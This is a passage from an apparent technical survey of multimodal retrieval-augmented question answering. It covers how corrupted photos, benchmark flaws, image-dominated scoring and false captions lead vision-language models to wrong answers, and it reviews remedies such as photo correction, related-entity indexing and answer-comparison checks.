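Another approach is to improve the photo so that the search is less likely to fail. To test this, Zhang and colleagues damaged 4,670 photos in ten ways each for *Fix Before Search*, producing 46,700 faulty queries. The changes included rotating, mirroring or blurring the photo, placing it in a grid with three unrelated pictures, and showing it on a screen in a cluttered scene.

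The main test compares the photo's embedding with text passages and measures the share of queries with the right passage in the top five. That share fell by 98.6% for photos shown on a screen and by 80.6% for photos in a grid. Rotation reduced it by 49%, mirroring by 33.5%, noise by 12.3%, blur by 5.2% and changes in brightness by 4.7%. Brightness had little effect here, but low light was one of the hardest conditions in CRAG-MM. The results may differ because artificially darkening a good photo removes less detail than taking one in the dark, and because the CRAG-MM scores cover the whole answer, not just the search.

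Some examples show how a visual mismatch leads from the photo, through the search, to a wrong answer. For an overexposed photo of the Casa de les Punxes, a building in Barcelona, the search returned an article on Art Nouveau, and the system named the wrong architect from it, Lluís Domènech i Montaner. With the brightness corrected, the search found the article on the building itself, and the system correctly named Josep Puig i Cadafalch. In another case, a photo of Thun Castle in Switzerland was in a grid with other pictures. The search returned an article on Reinhardsbrunn, and the system placed the castle in Germany. Cropping the photo fixed this.

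Correcting the photo can also prevent errors unrelated to the search. For a photo of Lake Sils in Switzerland, the search found the right article, but the system answered "United States", apparently because of a watermark that read "San Francisco, California". Once a white patch covered the watermark, the system named the right country.

Zhang and colleagues first used their knowledge of how they had altered each photo to measure how much a perfect correction would help. Undoing the fault recovered most of the loss for rotated and mirrored photos and for those on a screen. It helped little with blur and noise, since removing them also removes some detail. The researchers then gave models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite editing tools and let them choose which to use. The models improved the results only slightly, mostly on rotated and mirrored photos, and sometimes made them worse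 by picking the wrong tool or settings. Training a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 1,000 examples produced gains for nearly every fault. But the training and test photos had the same ten artificial faults, so these gains do not show that the model could correct the mixed faults of a real photo.

A smaller test used Google Lens to search with 25 photos. Answers based on the undamaged photos were right 56% of the time. Averaged over the ten faults, accuracy was about 35% with the damaged photos, 29% after an untrained model tried to correct them, 46% after the trained model tried, and 49% with perfect corrections. A single answer changes the accuracy for one fault by four points, so only the large differences are informative. One of the large differences was for the grid, where accuracy was 16% without correction and 64% with a perfect crop.

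Cropping helps less when the collection contains many similar objects. On the CRAG-MM questions, Oh and colleagues used a separate model to find the object and searched with a crop of it. Their full system raised GPT-5's accuracy by 13.3 points over no search, but cropping contributed only 0.7 of those points. Cropping with hand-drawn boxes did no better for GPT-5. A crop removes the cars parked on either side of the Tiguan from the query photo but leaves similar cars in the collection.

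They also found that cropping the photo improved image search, especially when it was unclear which object the question was about. However, most models named the object slightly less accurately from a crop than from the whole photo, probably because the surroundings give useful clues. Their system therefore searches with the crop but gives the model the original photo.

Kim and colleagues report a larger benefit from cropping with PixSearch, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained to decide when and how to search. It can search with text, the whole photo, or one region of the photo, in which case it first outlines the object. Compared with a version that always searched with the whole photo, the full system raised right answers on CRAG-MM from 31.2% to 36.9% and lowered wrong ones from 50.5% to 40.7%, though wrong answers still outnumbered right ones. Abstentions rose from 18.1% to 21.6%,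 and truthfulness rose from −19.3 to −3.8. Most of the gain came from the crops, since a version restricted to region searches was wrong on 42.3% of questions. Wrong answers fell more on photos from glasses (9.6 points) than on ordinary photos (4.3 points).

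## Wikipedia searches that return the wrong article: InfoSeek, Encyclopedic-VQA and RETINA

InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA are older and simpler than CRAG-MM. Each pairs a photo of an entity with a question that the entity's Wikipedia article should answer. Both record the correct article, so researchers can check whether a search found it and can also test how a model answers when given that article.

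Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced InfoSeek in *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* One of its photos shows the church of Dominus Flevit, with questions about who designed it (Antonio Barluzzi) and when it was built (1955). Annotators wrote 8,900 of the questions by looking at pictures of an entity, a 15-word description and the section titles of its Wikipedia article, then asking what they wanted to know. Other annotators found the answers in the article. Chen and colleagues generated 1.35 million more examples by putting facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, into question templates.

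*Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark of 221,000 question-and-answer pairs, mostly about species and landmarks, with up to five photos for each pair. Systems search two million Wikipedia articles for the answers. The questions name their subject only by type, such as "this monastery", so the system has to identify it from the photo. In a typical example, the system is given a photo of Point Reyes Lighthouse and has to find the year the lighthouse became automated, which is 1975.

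A search that uses only the words of such a question rarely finds the right material. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an encoder from the CLIP family in *MG2-RAG*. Comparing the question with article text put the right material in the first five results for 4.1% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions and 0.7% of InfoSeek questions. Comparing the photo with the same text raised these figures to 62.6% and 76.3%.

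### The cost of a wrong article

Mensink and colleagues used Google Lens to name the entity in each photo, then gave the matching article to PaLM, Google's text-only language model. Lens led to the right article for 47.4% of the questions. PaLM answered 77.7% of those correctly, but only 21.2% of the rest. Given the question alone, it was right 19.7% of the time, so it was about as accurate with a wrong article as with none. This comparison is rough, because the questions on which Lens failed may differ from the others.

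Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval* using MuKA, a newer search method that compares the photo and question with each article's text and main picture. In the November 2026 version of the study, the vision-language model VILA-13B answered questions using MuKA's top five articles. On InfoSeek, MuKA's recall@5 was 51.7%, and VILA answered 41.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.5% when it was given the right article. On Encyclopedic-VQA, recall@5 was 64.9%, and VILA's accuracy was 60.7% with retrieved articles and 88.2% with the right one.

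These figures allow a rough estimate of VILA's accuracy when the search missed the right article. Suppose that VILA was as accurate with the right article among five as it was in the correct-evidence condition. Successful searches would then account for 0.517 × 76.5 = 39.6 of the 41.0 points on InfoSeek, and 0.649 × 88.2 = 57.2 of the 60.7 on Encyclopedic-VQA. When the search missed, VILA would have answered only about 3% of InfoSeek questions and 10% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions correctly. Both estimates are probably low, because four irrelevant articles must make the right one somewhat harder to use.

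Newer models also gain from search. Dai and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with and without their search method, MG²-RAG, which links the entities named in articles to matching regions of the articles' pictures. With MG²-RAG, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 40.3% to 60.3% on Encyclopedic-VQA and from 29.3% to 39.3% on InfoSeek. The InfoSeek result is surprisingly low, since MG²-RAG put the right material in the first five results for 78.9% of the questions. VILA did slightly better with a much weaker search, but Lee and colleagues had trained it for this task, and the two studies may not have used the same test questions.

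Both benchmarks measure only accuracy, so the share of failures that were hallucinations rather than abstentions is unknown. However, Mensink and colleagues remark that vision-language models generally give wrong answers to such questions with high confidence.

### Errors that remain with the right article

Even with the right article, VILA failed on almost a quarter of the InfoSeek questions and an eighth of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions, so a better search could not have prevented these errors. Some come from misreading the article, and how many depends heavily on the model. Given the right article, PaLM answered 78.4% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions correctly and GPT-3 77.4%, but PaLI, an early vision-language model, answered only 29.7%. Given just the section that contains the answer, the three reached 87.0%, 82.1% and 48.8%. Finding the relevant passage in a long article is evidently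 part of the difficulty.

The entity's name alone helped much less, raising PaLM's accuracy from 19.7% to 31.0%. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) reports the same pattern for questions about an entity's detailed visual attributes. Providing the entity's name gave limited help, and providing the exact supporting sentence improved performance by 18% over providing the name.

Other errors come from the benchmarks. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues used a language model to check whether each recorded answer was supported by its article, and found no support for about 22% of InfoSeek answers and 1% of Encyclopedic-VQA answers. For example, InfoSeek gives the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial as 10 feet, but that figure isn't in the article that systems are supposed to use. A model that correctly reports that the article gives no elevation gets no credit. InfoSeek's automatically generated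 answers come from Wikidata, while the systems search Wikipedia, and the two don't always agree. Chen and colleagues removed answers they could not find in the articles, so it is unclear why so many unsupported ones remain.

The audit also classed 47% of InfoSeek questions and 59% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions as ambiguous. For example, "How big can this plant become?" could refer to height or spread, but the benchmark accepts only one of them. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues repaired a set of 1,924 InfoSeek questions, which reversed the ranking of two systems. ReflectiVA scored 37.3% and IBA 34.5% on the original questions, but on the repaired ones ReflectiVA scored 38.1% and IBA 42.4%. IBA comes from *Ground Then Rank*, which shares three authors with the audit, so an independent repair would be a useful check. Still, the images, search settings and models stayed the same, so a lead of a few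 points on the original InfoSeek is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

### How a photo can outvote a question

The search described at the start of this reference reduces a whole photo to one embedding. MuKA instead uses late interaction, which keeps a separate embedding for each token, either a piece of text (often a word) or a piece of visual information from the photo. *Fine-grained Late-interaction Multi-modal Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Visual Question Answering* (2023) introduced this token-level matching to questions about photos.

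If the query Q has tokens q₁ to qₘ and a document D has tokens d₁ to dₙ, the document's score is

s(Q, D) = Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(qᵢ, dⱼ),

where sim is cosine similarity. For each query token, the system finds the most similar token anywhere in the document. It then adds up these best similarities. Words in the question can match words in the article while parts of the photo match parts of the article's picture.

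Every query token has an equal place in the sum, so the more numerous kind can dominate. In an invented example, a user photographs a lake and asks which Roman fort stands near it. The query has six image tokens and three text tokens. The article about the lake has a picture of it, so each image token finds a match of 0.9, but the article barely mentions the fort, so each text token finds only 0.4. The fort's own article has a picture of grassy earthworks and a text that fits the question well, which gives 0.5 for each image token and 0.9 for each text token. The scores are

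lake: 6 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.4 = 6.6

fort: 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.9 = 5.7.

The lake's article ranks first, although the fort's article contains the answer. With two image tokens instead of six, the fort's article would rank first, with a score of 3.7 to the lake's 3.0.

Training could correct this imbalance by changing the embeddings, but only if the training questions require it. Those in InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA don't, because the photo always shows the subject of the right article. Lee and colleagues call this a "visual shortcut". To measure it, they trained a version of MuKA that received the photo without the question. It kept nearly 90% of the full version's recall on Encyclopedic-VQA. The shortcut is mostly harmless when someone photographs a church and asks when it was built, because the search only has to identify the church. But high recall on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a search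 takes the question into account.

Most of the photos also have a single obvious subject. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues tested photos without one by placing a second photo beside the first. For example, they put a photo of Lake Turgoyak next to one of Elk Lake and changed the question to refer to the lake "on the right". On InfoSeek, recall@1 fell from 43.1% to 14.7% when the second photo showed something of the same kind, and to 20.4% when it showed something different. Adding a blank panel instead reduced it to 26.2%, so the changed layout alone accounted for more than half of the drop to 14.7%. The initial search compared whole images and never received the words "on the right". EchoSight, a system that reranks the search results, could not correct for this, and its answer accuracy fell from 38.7% to 15.9% with a second photo of the same kind.

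### When the answer is in a related article

Lee and colleagues built RETINA, a benchmark in which the photo shows something related to the subject of the right article rather than the subject itself. One question shows Llyn Trawsfynydd, a lake in Wales, and asks which Roman fort is on the slope of a spur to the northeast. The answer is Tomen y Mur, which has its own article.

To make such questions, a language model (Qwen2.5-32B) first lists the entities an article mentions and describes how each relates to the article's subject. Software picks one entity for the photo and another as an extra clue. The model then writes a question whose answer is the article's subject, referring to the entity in the photo only by a phrase such as "this lake". It then rewords the question to share fewer words with the article. Lee and colleagues discarded any question for which a keyword search still returned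 the right article in its top five results.

This produced 120,000 training questions. For the test set, three people reviewed about 6,800 questions and judged 98.4% of them factually valid, but kept only 29% because a test question had to require the photo and have exactly one correct answer. The resulting 2,000 questions are split equally between articles that also appear in the training data ("seen") and articles that don't ("unseen").

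The table compares MuKA with MIMIR, a method Lee and colleagues designed for such questions. All figures are percentages, and VILA-13B generated all the answers.

| Test questions | MuKA: recall@5 | MuKA: right answers | MIMIR: recall@5 | MIMIR: right answers | Right answers with the correct article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 51.7 | 41.0 | 53.3 | 43.2 | 76.5 |
| Encyclopedic-VQA | 64.9 | 60.7 | 65.8 | 62.2 | 88.2 |
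| RETINA, seen | 20.8 | 18.7 | 43.2 | 32.7 | 68.5 |
| RETINA, unseen | 8.6 | 12.2 | 36.9 | 31.6 | 70.2 |

MuKA's recall@5 fell to 20.8% on seen articles and 8.6% on unseen ones, even though its training included RETINA questions. PreFLMR, a related method that indexes only the text of articles, did slightly better, with 23.6% and 11.1%. The pictures that help MuKA on the older benchmarks apparently made its results worse here.

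Lee and colleagues also counted how often the search returned an article that was about the thing in the photo but lacked the answer, such as the article on the lake. MuKA ranked this kind of article first more often than it ranked the right one first. When it retrieved such an article, the right one was missing from the top five 78% of the time.

An article whose picture matches the photo can therefore lack the answer, which may be in an article with a different picture. In the case of the two churches, the retrieved article was about the wrong building. The lake's article is about the right lake, and comparing its picture with the photo would only confirm that. The same comparison would count against the article on Tomen y Mur. A system that rejects every article whose picture differs from the photo could discard the only one with the answer, so it also has to check what information the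 question requires.

### Indexing pictures of related entities

MIMIR extends MuKA, which indexes each article's text with one picture of its subject. MIMIR also finds the entities that the article mentions and adds the main picture from each entity's own article, for an average of 4.3 extra pictures per article. A learned marker shows which words in the text refer to the entity in each picture.

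With this method, the article on the fort would also have a picture of the lake. In the invented example, suppose this raises the best match for each image token from 0.5 to 0.85. The article's score becomes 6 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.9 = 7.8, above the 6.6 of the lake's article. Most of the score still comes from the photo.

MIMIR's recall@5 on RETINA was 43.2% for seen articles and 36.9% for unseen ones. It did slightly better than MuKA on the older benchmarks too. A version trained only on Encyclopedic-VQA still reached 34.0% on unseen RETINA articles, so the gain did not depend on training on RETINA's questions.

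MIMIR stores 2.3 times as many tokens as a single-picture index, and a larger index might improve recall whatever the extra tokens represent. Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by enlarging the indexes of the other methods to the same size:

- Adding more embeddings to MuKA, with no new pictures, barely changed its recall on RETINA (21.2% seen, 8.9% unseen).
- Adding cropped and flipped copies of each article's main picture lowered it to 17.2% and 6.3%.
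- Adding text about the related entities to PreFLMR raised its recall on RETINA to 27.2% and 14.7%, but reduced it from 40.7% to 27.3% on InfoSeek and from 63.9% to 43.1% on Encyclopedic-VQA. The extra text made irrelevant articles look relevant.

Another test kept the number of pictures fixed but replaced some with pictures of unrelated entities. Recall on seen articles fell from 43.2% to 36.8% when 30% of the pictures were replaced. Together, these tests are good evidence that the gain comes from which entities the pictures show.

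RETINA suits MIMIR unusually well. Its questions come from links between an article's subject and the entities the article mentions, and MIMIR indexes pictures of those same entities, found with the same language model. Lee and colleagues present RETINA as a complement to the older benchmarks and don't estimate how often people ask such questions. The extra pictures would not help with a question that depends on a link the article doesn't mention.

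Even with MIMIR, the top five results lacked the right article for more than half of the RETINA questions. A stronger answering model partly compensated for this. Without any search, GPT-4o correctly answered 35.6% of the seen questions and 37.5% of the unseen ones, more than VILA did with MIMIR. With MIMIR's results, GPT-4o answered 55.8% and 57.2% correctly.

### When searching is worse than not searching

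On another benchmark, GPT-4o did lose accuracy when it searched. *CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, September 2026) tested systems on 1,863 questions that require evidence from both Wikipedia articles and images. The questions themselves are text only, so the results bear only indirectly on questions about photos. A question might, for instance, describe how something looks and ask for a fact about a related entity. The longest chain of links between the answer and a piece of evidence averages 3.5 steps.

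Without search, GPT-4o gave an exactly correct answer to 24.3% of the questions. Cai and colleagues found that it did worse when it answered with material from either of two retrieval systems. It scored 14.2% with M²RAG, 19.0% with mKG-RAG searching images, and 19.2% with mKG-RAG searching text. With all the correct text and images, it scored 66.1%, so it could use good evidence.

M²RAG found at least one relevant item in its top five results for 71.0% of the questions, but on average it found only 32.2% of the items a question required. Cai and colleagues conclude that incomplete, distracting evidence misled the model. The size of the harm depends on the measure, though. To count as exactly correct, an answer must include every required item and nothing unsupported. On a measure that gives partial credit, M²RAG scored 27.5 and GPT-4o without search scored 27.6, so some of the answers M²RAG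 no longer got exactly right may still have been partly right. mKG-RAG was not fully tested, because its usual search needs a photo and these questions have none.

Search can also lower accuracy when there is a photo. On InfoSeek, Chen and colleagues compared a system that used CLIP to find Wikipedia articles with a version of PaLI-17B that they had trained on the benchmark and that answered without searching. The search system did better overall on human-written questions, but PaLI did better on coarse questions, such as which continent a building is on. PaLI also did better on the least-viewed entities, especially when the question was about geography. A model can often infer a continent from the architecture or landscape without identifying the building. The search system first had to identify the entity with CLIP, which was right only 22.2% of the time.

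Dai and colleagues report much larger losses for two other systems, VaLiK and MMGraphRAG, which convert pictures into text before building their indexes. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the answering model, they scored 15.2% and 16.5% on Encyclopedic-VQA, compared with 23.2% for the same model without search. On InfoSeek they scored 2.5% and 0.5%, compared with 23.7% without search. Both systems searched a reduced collection of 5,000 items because building their indexes took so many resources. Scores as low as 0.5% also suggest a problem besides misleading evidence, such as answers in a form that the scoring did not accept.

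A poor search can lower accuracy less when the model already knows little. Without search, VILA answered 10.1% of the unseen RETINA questions correctly. With MuKA's search results, which included the right article for only 8.6% of the questions, it answered 12.2% correctly.

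## Documents that contradict the photo: GIB-200K and tests of deference to text

If a photo shows a red door and a retrieved passage says the door is green, a model that can recognise colours has enough information to reject the passage. Researchers test whether models do so by giving them a photo, a false statement about it, and a question that the photo answers.

Basavaraj and Chandel built GIB-200K for such tests, with 200,000 questions about everyday photos from COCO, a large collection of captioned pictures. A third of the questions ask which object of a given type is in the photo ("What animal is shown in the image?"), a third ask about colour, and a third about position. Each question has a correct caption. The false captions change only the answer, always to something close to the truth, such as another animal, a similar colour, or "under" instead of "on". For example, "A dog asleep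 on a sofa" might become "A cat asleep on a sofa".

### One changed word

Basavaraj and Chandel tested four small open models from 2024 and 2025 on a fixed sample of 2,000 questions: LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion parameters), Qwen2-VL (7 billion), InternVL3 (8 billion) and a LLaVA model with 0.5 billion parameters, called LLaVA-0.5B here. Given the photo and the correct caption, the models answered 92.5% to 94.2% of the questions correctly.

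Adding 20 false captions to the correct one reduced accuracy to 48.7% for InternVL3, 36.6% for Qwen2-VL, 28.1% for LLaVA-1.6 and 20.2% for LLaVA-0.5B. In another test, a single false caption replaced the correct one. InternVL3 then gave the caption's answer to 34.8% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 47.9% for Qwen2-VL, 62.3% for LLaVA-1.6 and 71.4% for LLaVA-0.5B.

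Averaged over all the difficult conditions, accuracy was between 41.3% and 59.9%. This average is hard to interpret because it also includes questions that few people could answer, which have no caption and a badly degraded photo, in some cases a crop that shows only 5% of the object.

The models' accuracy with a clear photo and no caption is more informative. For LLaVA-1.6 it was about 75%, judging by the results of a remedy described below. A correct caption raised that to 94% and a false one lowered it to 32%, so false captions led LLaVA-1.6 to give many wrong answers where it could have been right without a caption. Basavaraj and Chandel conclude that the lost answers were never grounded in the photo. The results don't establish this, since a model could recognise a dog and still answer "cat" to match the caption.

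When the photo was so blurred that the models could answer only 44% to 50% of the questions from it, adding the correct caption raised their scores to 95% to 97%, slightly above their scores with a clear photo. A high score with correct evidence therefore shows very little about whether a model uses the photo.

### How an ideal observer would weigh the two

Since following the text is sometimes the right choice, Basavaraj and Chandel compare each model with an ideal observer, a standard from research on human perception that combines sources of evidence in the statistically best way. People come close to this standard when they judge an object by both sight and touch, relying more on whichever sense is more reliable at the time.

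Suppose the photo shows a dog and the caption says "cat". The model has to choose between the two, and its log-odds are

log (P(cat) / P(dog)).

Positive log-odds mean the model favours the document's answer, negative log-odds mean it favours the photo's, and zero means it finds both equally likely. Basavaraj and Chandel measure the log-odds four times for each question: with the photo alone, with the caption and a blank grey picture, with both photo and caption, and with neither. They subtract the last measurement, which captures any general preference for "cat" or "dog", from the other three. The results are x_I for the photo's evidence, x_T for the text's evidence and y for the two together.

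If the photo and the caption are independent sources, Bayes' rule says to multiply their probability ratios. Multiplying ratios means adding their logarithms, so an ideal observer has y = x_I + x_T. A real model may give either source too much or too little weight, which the fitted equation allows for:

y = w_I x_I + w_T x_T.

In an invented example, the photo's evidence is −1.1 and the text's is +1.0. The ideal observer adds them to get −0.1, so the photo narrowly wins and the answer is "dog". LLaVA-1.6 has fitted weights of 0.63 for the photo and 0.78 for the text, which gives

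0.63 × (−1.1) + 0.78 × 1.0 = +0.09,

so the text wins and the answer is "cat". The model had slightly better evidence for the dog and lost it in combining the two sources.

A model can also give the photo too much weight. If blur weakens the photo's evidence to −0.8, adding the text's +1 gives an ideal sum of +0.2, so the model should follow the text. InternVL3, which weights the photo at 0.90 and the text at 0.61, gets −0.72 + 0.61 = −0.11 and follows the photo. Basavaraj and Chandel call overweighting the text "Knowledge Inertia" and overweighting the photo "Sensory Capture". Both terms are relative to the model's own evidence, so a model with poor vision doesn't count as biased just because it relies on clear text.

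Noise in these measurements would make the fitted weights too small, so Basavaraj and Chandel asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two options, and used the differences to correct the fit. On simulated models with known weights, the corrected method recovered roughly the right weights. The ideal observer is only a rough description of the tested models, because the plain sum of the two kinds of evidence explained just 35% to 56% of the variation in their combined log-odds.

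### Following the text or preferring a word

A model that answers "cat" for a photo of a dog captioned as a cat may be following the caption, or it may just favour "cat" over "dog" in photos of this kind. GIB-200K separates these explanations with flip pairs, which match that question with one about a photo of a cat captioned as a dog. A model that follows the text answers "cat" and then "dog", while a model that follows the photo answers "dog" and then "cat". A model that gives the same answer both times follows neither consistently.

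The table shows the fitted weights and the results for 816 flip pairs, with the pairs in per cent.

| Model | Photo weight | Text weight | Text weight ÷ photo weight | Followed text in both | Followed photo in both | Same answer in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 15 | 52 | 33 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 18 | 47 | 35 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 41 | 19 | 41 |
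| LLaVA-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 56 | 16 | 28 |

Both LLaVA models overweight the text, InternVL3 overweights the photo, and Qwen2-VL is close to balanced. Yet even InternVL3 gave up a third of its correct answers when shown a false caption, so a model that favors the photo on average can still hallucinate often when the text is wrong.

LLaVA-1.6 gave the same answer to both questions in a pair as often as it followed the text. Basavaraj and Chandel attribute such pairs to a preference for one concept, but some may reflect poor vision. A model that can't tell orange from red could answer "red" both times without preferring the word. A one-way test would have counted about half of these pairs as text-following, not all of them as Basavaraj and Chandel say, because an unchanged answer matches the caption in one question and the photo in the other.

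### When the text is simply stronger evidence

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* applies a similar test to four other small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Its 2,765 questions concern photos and scanned documents. The researchers blurred the images, replaced random words in the accompanying passages, and fitted the two weights on cases where at most one source was damaged. They used these weights to predict the models' choices on new questions where both were damaged. The predictions explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three of the models and 69% for Gemma3. A simpler rule, in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident, did much worse. The models therefore seem to blend the two sources.

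With undamaged inputs, the text's evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image's. This is unsurprising, because the passage states its answer outright while the model has to interpret the image. On one set of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5 gave text about 0.675 times the weight it gave the image, but the text's evidence was 2.88 times as strong, so overall the text contributed 1.94 times as much to the answer. An earlier study called this behaviour "blind faith in text". For a model like Qwen3.5, better vision might help more than giving the image even more weight.

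The additive rule also helps to explain a steep drop that *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports for Qwen3-VL-8B. From the image alone, the model answered 85.4% of the questions correctly, and heavy blur lowered this only to 65.1%. When a conflicting text was present, the same blur cut the share of answers that matched the image from 47.3% to 3.2%. An ideal observer could behave similarly. In the dog example, if blur weakens the photo's evidence from −1.1 to −0.5, the photo alone still gives the right answer, but its sum with the caption's +1.0 rises from −0.1 to +0.5, so the observer follows the false caption.

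*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) describes an earlier test in which nine models estimated lengths, positions and distances from text, images or both. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with text alone but made poor use of the images when it had both. Other models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, did best with both. A model's accuracy with one source therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how well it combines two.

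### The preference changes with the test

A model that favours the photo on one benchmark may favour the text on another. InternVL3 favoured the photo on GIB-200K, but in the tests by Pan and colleagues it gave the text's answer 57% of the time and the image's 30%. *Grounding on Request* (Dassen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of reversal within a single study. On COCO-CF, a set of natural photos and captions that differ in one object, Qwen3.5-4B gave the text's answer 84% of the time and the image's 16%. On Ground-CF, which covers colours, shapes, counts and positions, it gave the image's answer 70% of the time and the text's 23%.

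These reversals make it risky to correct a model by always pushing it towards the photo. Instructing the model to use the photo is another option, but Dassen and colleagues found it unreliable. They asked three small models to answer from the image, then edited the image and checked whether the answer changed to match. With Gemma-3-4B on COCO-CF, 33.6% of the answers were correct before the edit, but only 15.0% were correct both before and after. In nine of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, at least a quarter of the initially correct answers failed this check. Instructions to answer from the text were more reliable, since none of the 12 combinations had a failure rate that high.

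### Edited captions are not search results

GIB-200K involves no search. Its false captions match the photo in every detail except the one in question, which makes them unusually hard to dismiss. A page that a search returns by mistake usually differs from the photo in many ways, any of which could reveal the mismatch. But the questions in GIB-200K are easier than the traveller's, because their answers are always visible in a clear photo.

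The prompts also gave a model that detected the conflict no obvious way to mention it. They called for a single word or short phrase and did not specify which source to prefer or suggest reporting a disagreement. Basavaraj and Chandel ran the three larger models only in 4-bit versions, which store each parameter with less precision to save memory, so the absolute scores may differ from those of the original models. They did not test people, so their results don't show how often a person in a hurry would accept the caption's "cat".

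### Comparing answers with and without retrieval

If a model's answer changes when the retrieved documents are removed, the documents may be misleading. Basavaraj and Chandel tested three ways to use this signal. When the two answers disagree, the system can give the photo-only answer, give whichever answer the model is more confident in, or abstain. None of these requires further training, but the system has to generate a second answer. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (2025) describes a similar check, in which a model judges whether the two answers agree.

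The table gives percentage accuracy for a clear photo with a false caption and for a heavily blurred photo with a correct caption.

| Model | False caption: no check | Photo-only answer | More confident answer | Blurred photo: no check | Photo-only answer | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 54 | 73 | 65 | 97 | 44 | 94 |
| Qwen2-VL | 44 | 74 | 64 | 97 | 50 | 94 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 32 | 75 | 50 | 95 | 47 | 92 |
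| LLaVA-0.5B | 24 | 68 | 46 | 95 | 44 | 86 |

Falling back on the photo more than doubled LLaVA-1.6's accuracy when the caption was false, but halved it when the photo was blurred and the caption was correct. Choosing the more confident answer raised accuracy less with false captions but lowered it by only 3 to 9 points with blurred photos and correct captions, so it looks like the better choice for a system that can't detect which input is unreliable.

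Abstaining also made the models more accurate on the questions they still answered, but they answered fewer. With a false caption, LLaVA-1.6 answered 39% of the questions and got 81% of those right, while InternVL3 answered 62% and got 82% of those right. With a blurred photo and a correct caption, the models abstained on about half the questions, most of which they would have answered correctly.

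The truthfulness score makes these outcomes comparable. With a false caption, LLaVA-1.6 without a check scores 32 − 68 = −36. Abstaining raises this to about 24, and the photo-only answer to 50. With a blurred photo and a correct caption, the score is 90 without a check, about 43 with abstention and −6 with the photo-only answer. Abstention ranks second of the three policies in both cases.

This check suits questions that a clear photo can answer. To answer the traveller's question without retrieval, the model would have to recall the church's date from training or guess. A guess would usually differ from the retrieved date even if the search had found the right article, and using the guess instead would lose the benefit of searching.

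### Describing the photo before reading the text

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, test whether it helps to have the model describe the photo before it reads the text. They call the same model twice. In the first call, the model receives only the photo and the question, writes a description and states its confidence. In the second, it receives the question, the description and the text, but not the photo, and answers. The model is instructed to favour the description if the two conflict and the stated confidence is above 0.7. It may rely on the text if the confidence is below 0.4 or if the model described the relevant detail as not visible.

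The test has 998 cases, half with ordinary photos and half with strange AI-generated scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave. For each scene, another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote a question, the correct answer, and a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 499 strange scenes. The false sentence was available to the system in every column except the first and any whose heading indicates otherwise.

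| Model | Photo only, no text | Photo and text together | Description alone, without the text | Two calls, text in both | Two calls, text only in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 49.7 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 35.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 39.7 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 32.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
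| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 48.3 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

GPT-5.1's accuracy rose the most, from 7.9% to 84.2%, when the text was hidden in the first of two calls. Two calls that both included the text already reached 63.7%, so much of the gain did not depend on hiding it. Hiding the text in the first call added 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 3.5 to 8.2 points for four other models, but lowered Kimi K2.5's accuracy by 5.2 points. A single call that asked GPT-5.1 to list the visual and textual evidence separately before answering raised its accuracy to 73.5%. The two-call method took about one and a half times as long as a single call.

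The questions make the low scores hard to interpret. In one, about what food people usually heat in a microwave, the only correct answer is "ice cream", because that is what the picture shows. "Leftovers" would be a sensible answer to the question as worded. This may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 8.6% with no text to mislead it, and why five of the six models did better with a false sentence than with none. Only the prompt with text included an instruction to prioritise the image in a conflict, which hints at the kind of answer expected. Even an accurate sentence about the scene lowered GPT-5.1's score, from 26.3% to 17.8%, which deference to text can't explain.

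The results also depended on the source of the false sentences. When GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the strange scenes, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with photo and text together, and the two-call method raised this to 85.0%. The method lowered the scores of the other three models in this comparison, from 89% to 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 84% to 68% for Qwen3-VL Instruct, and from 88% to 72% for Kimi K2.5. Lai and Huang recommend testing a model on a small sample of the text it will receive before deciding whether to use the method.

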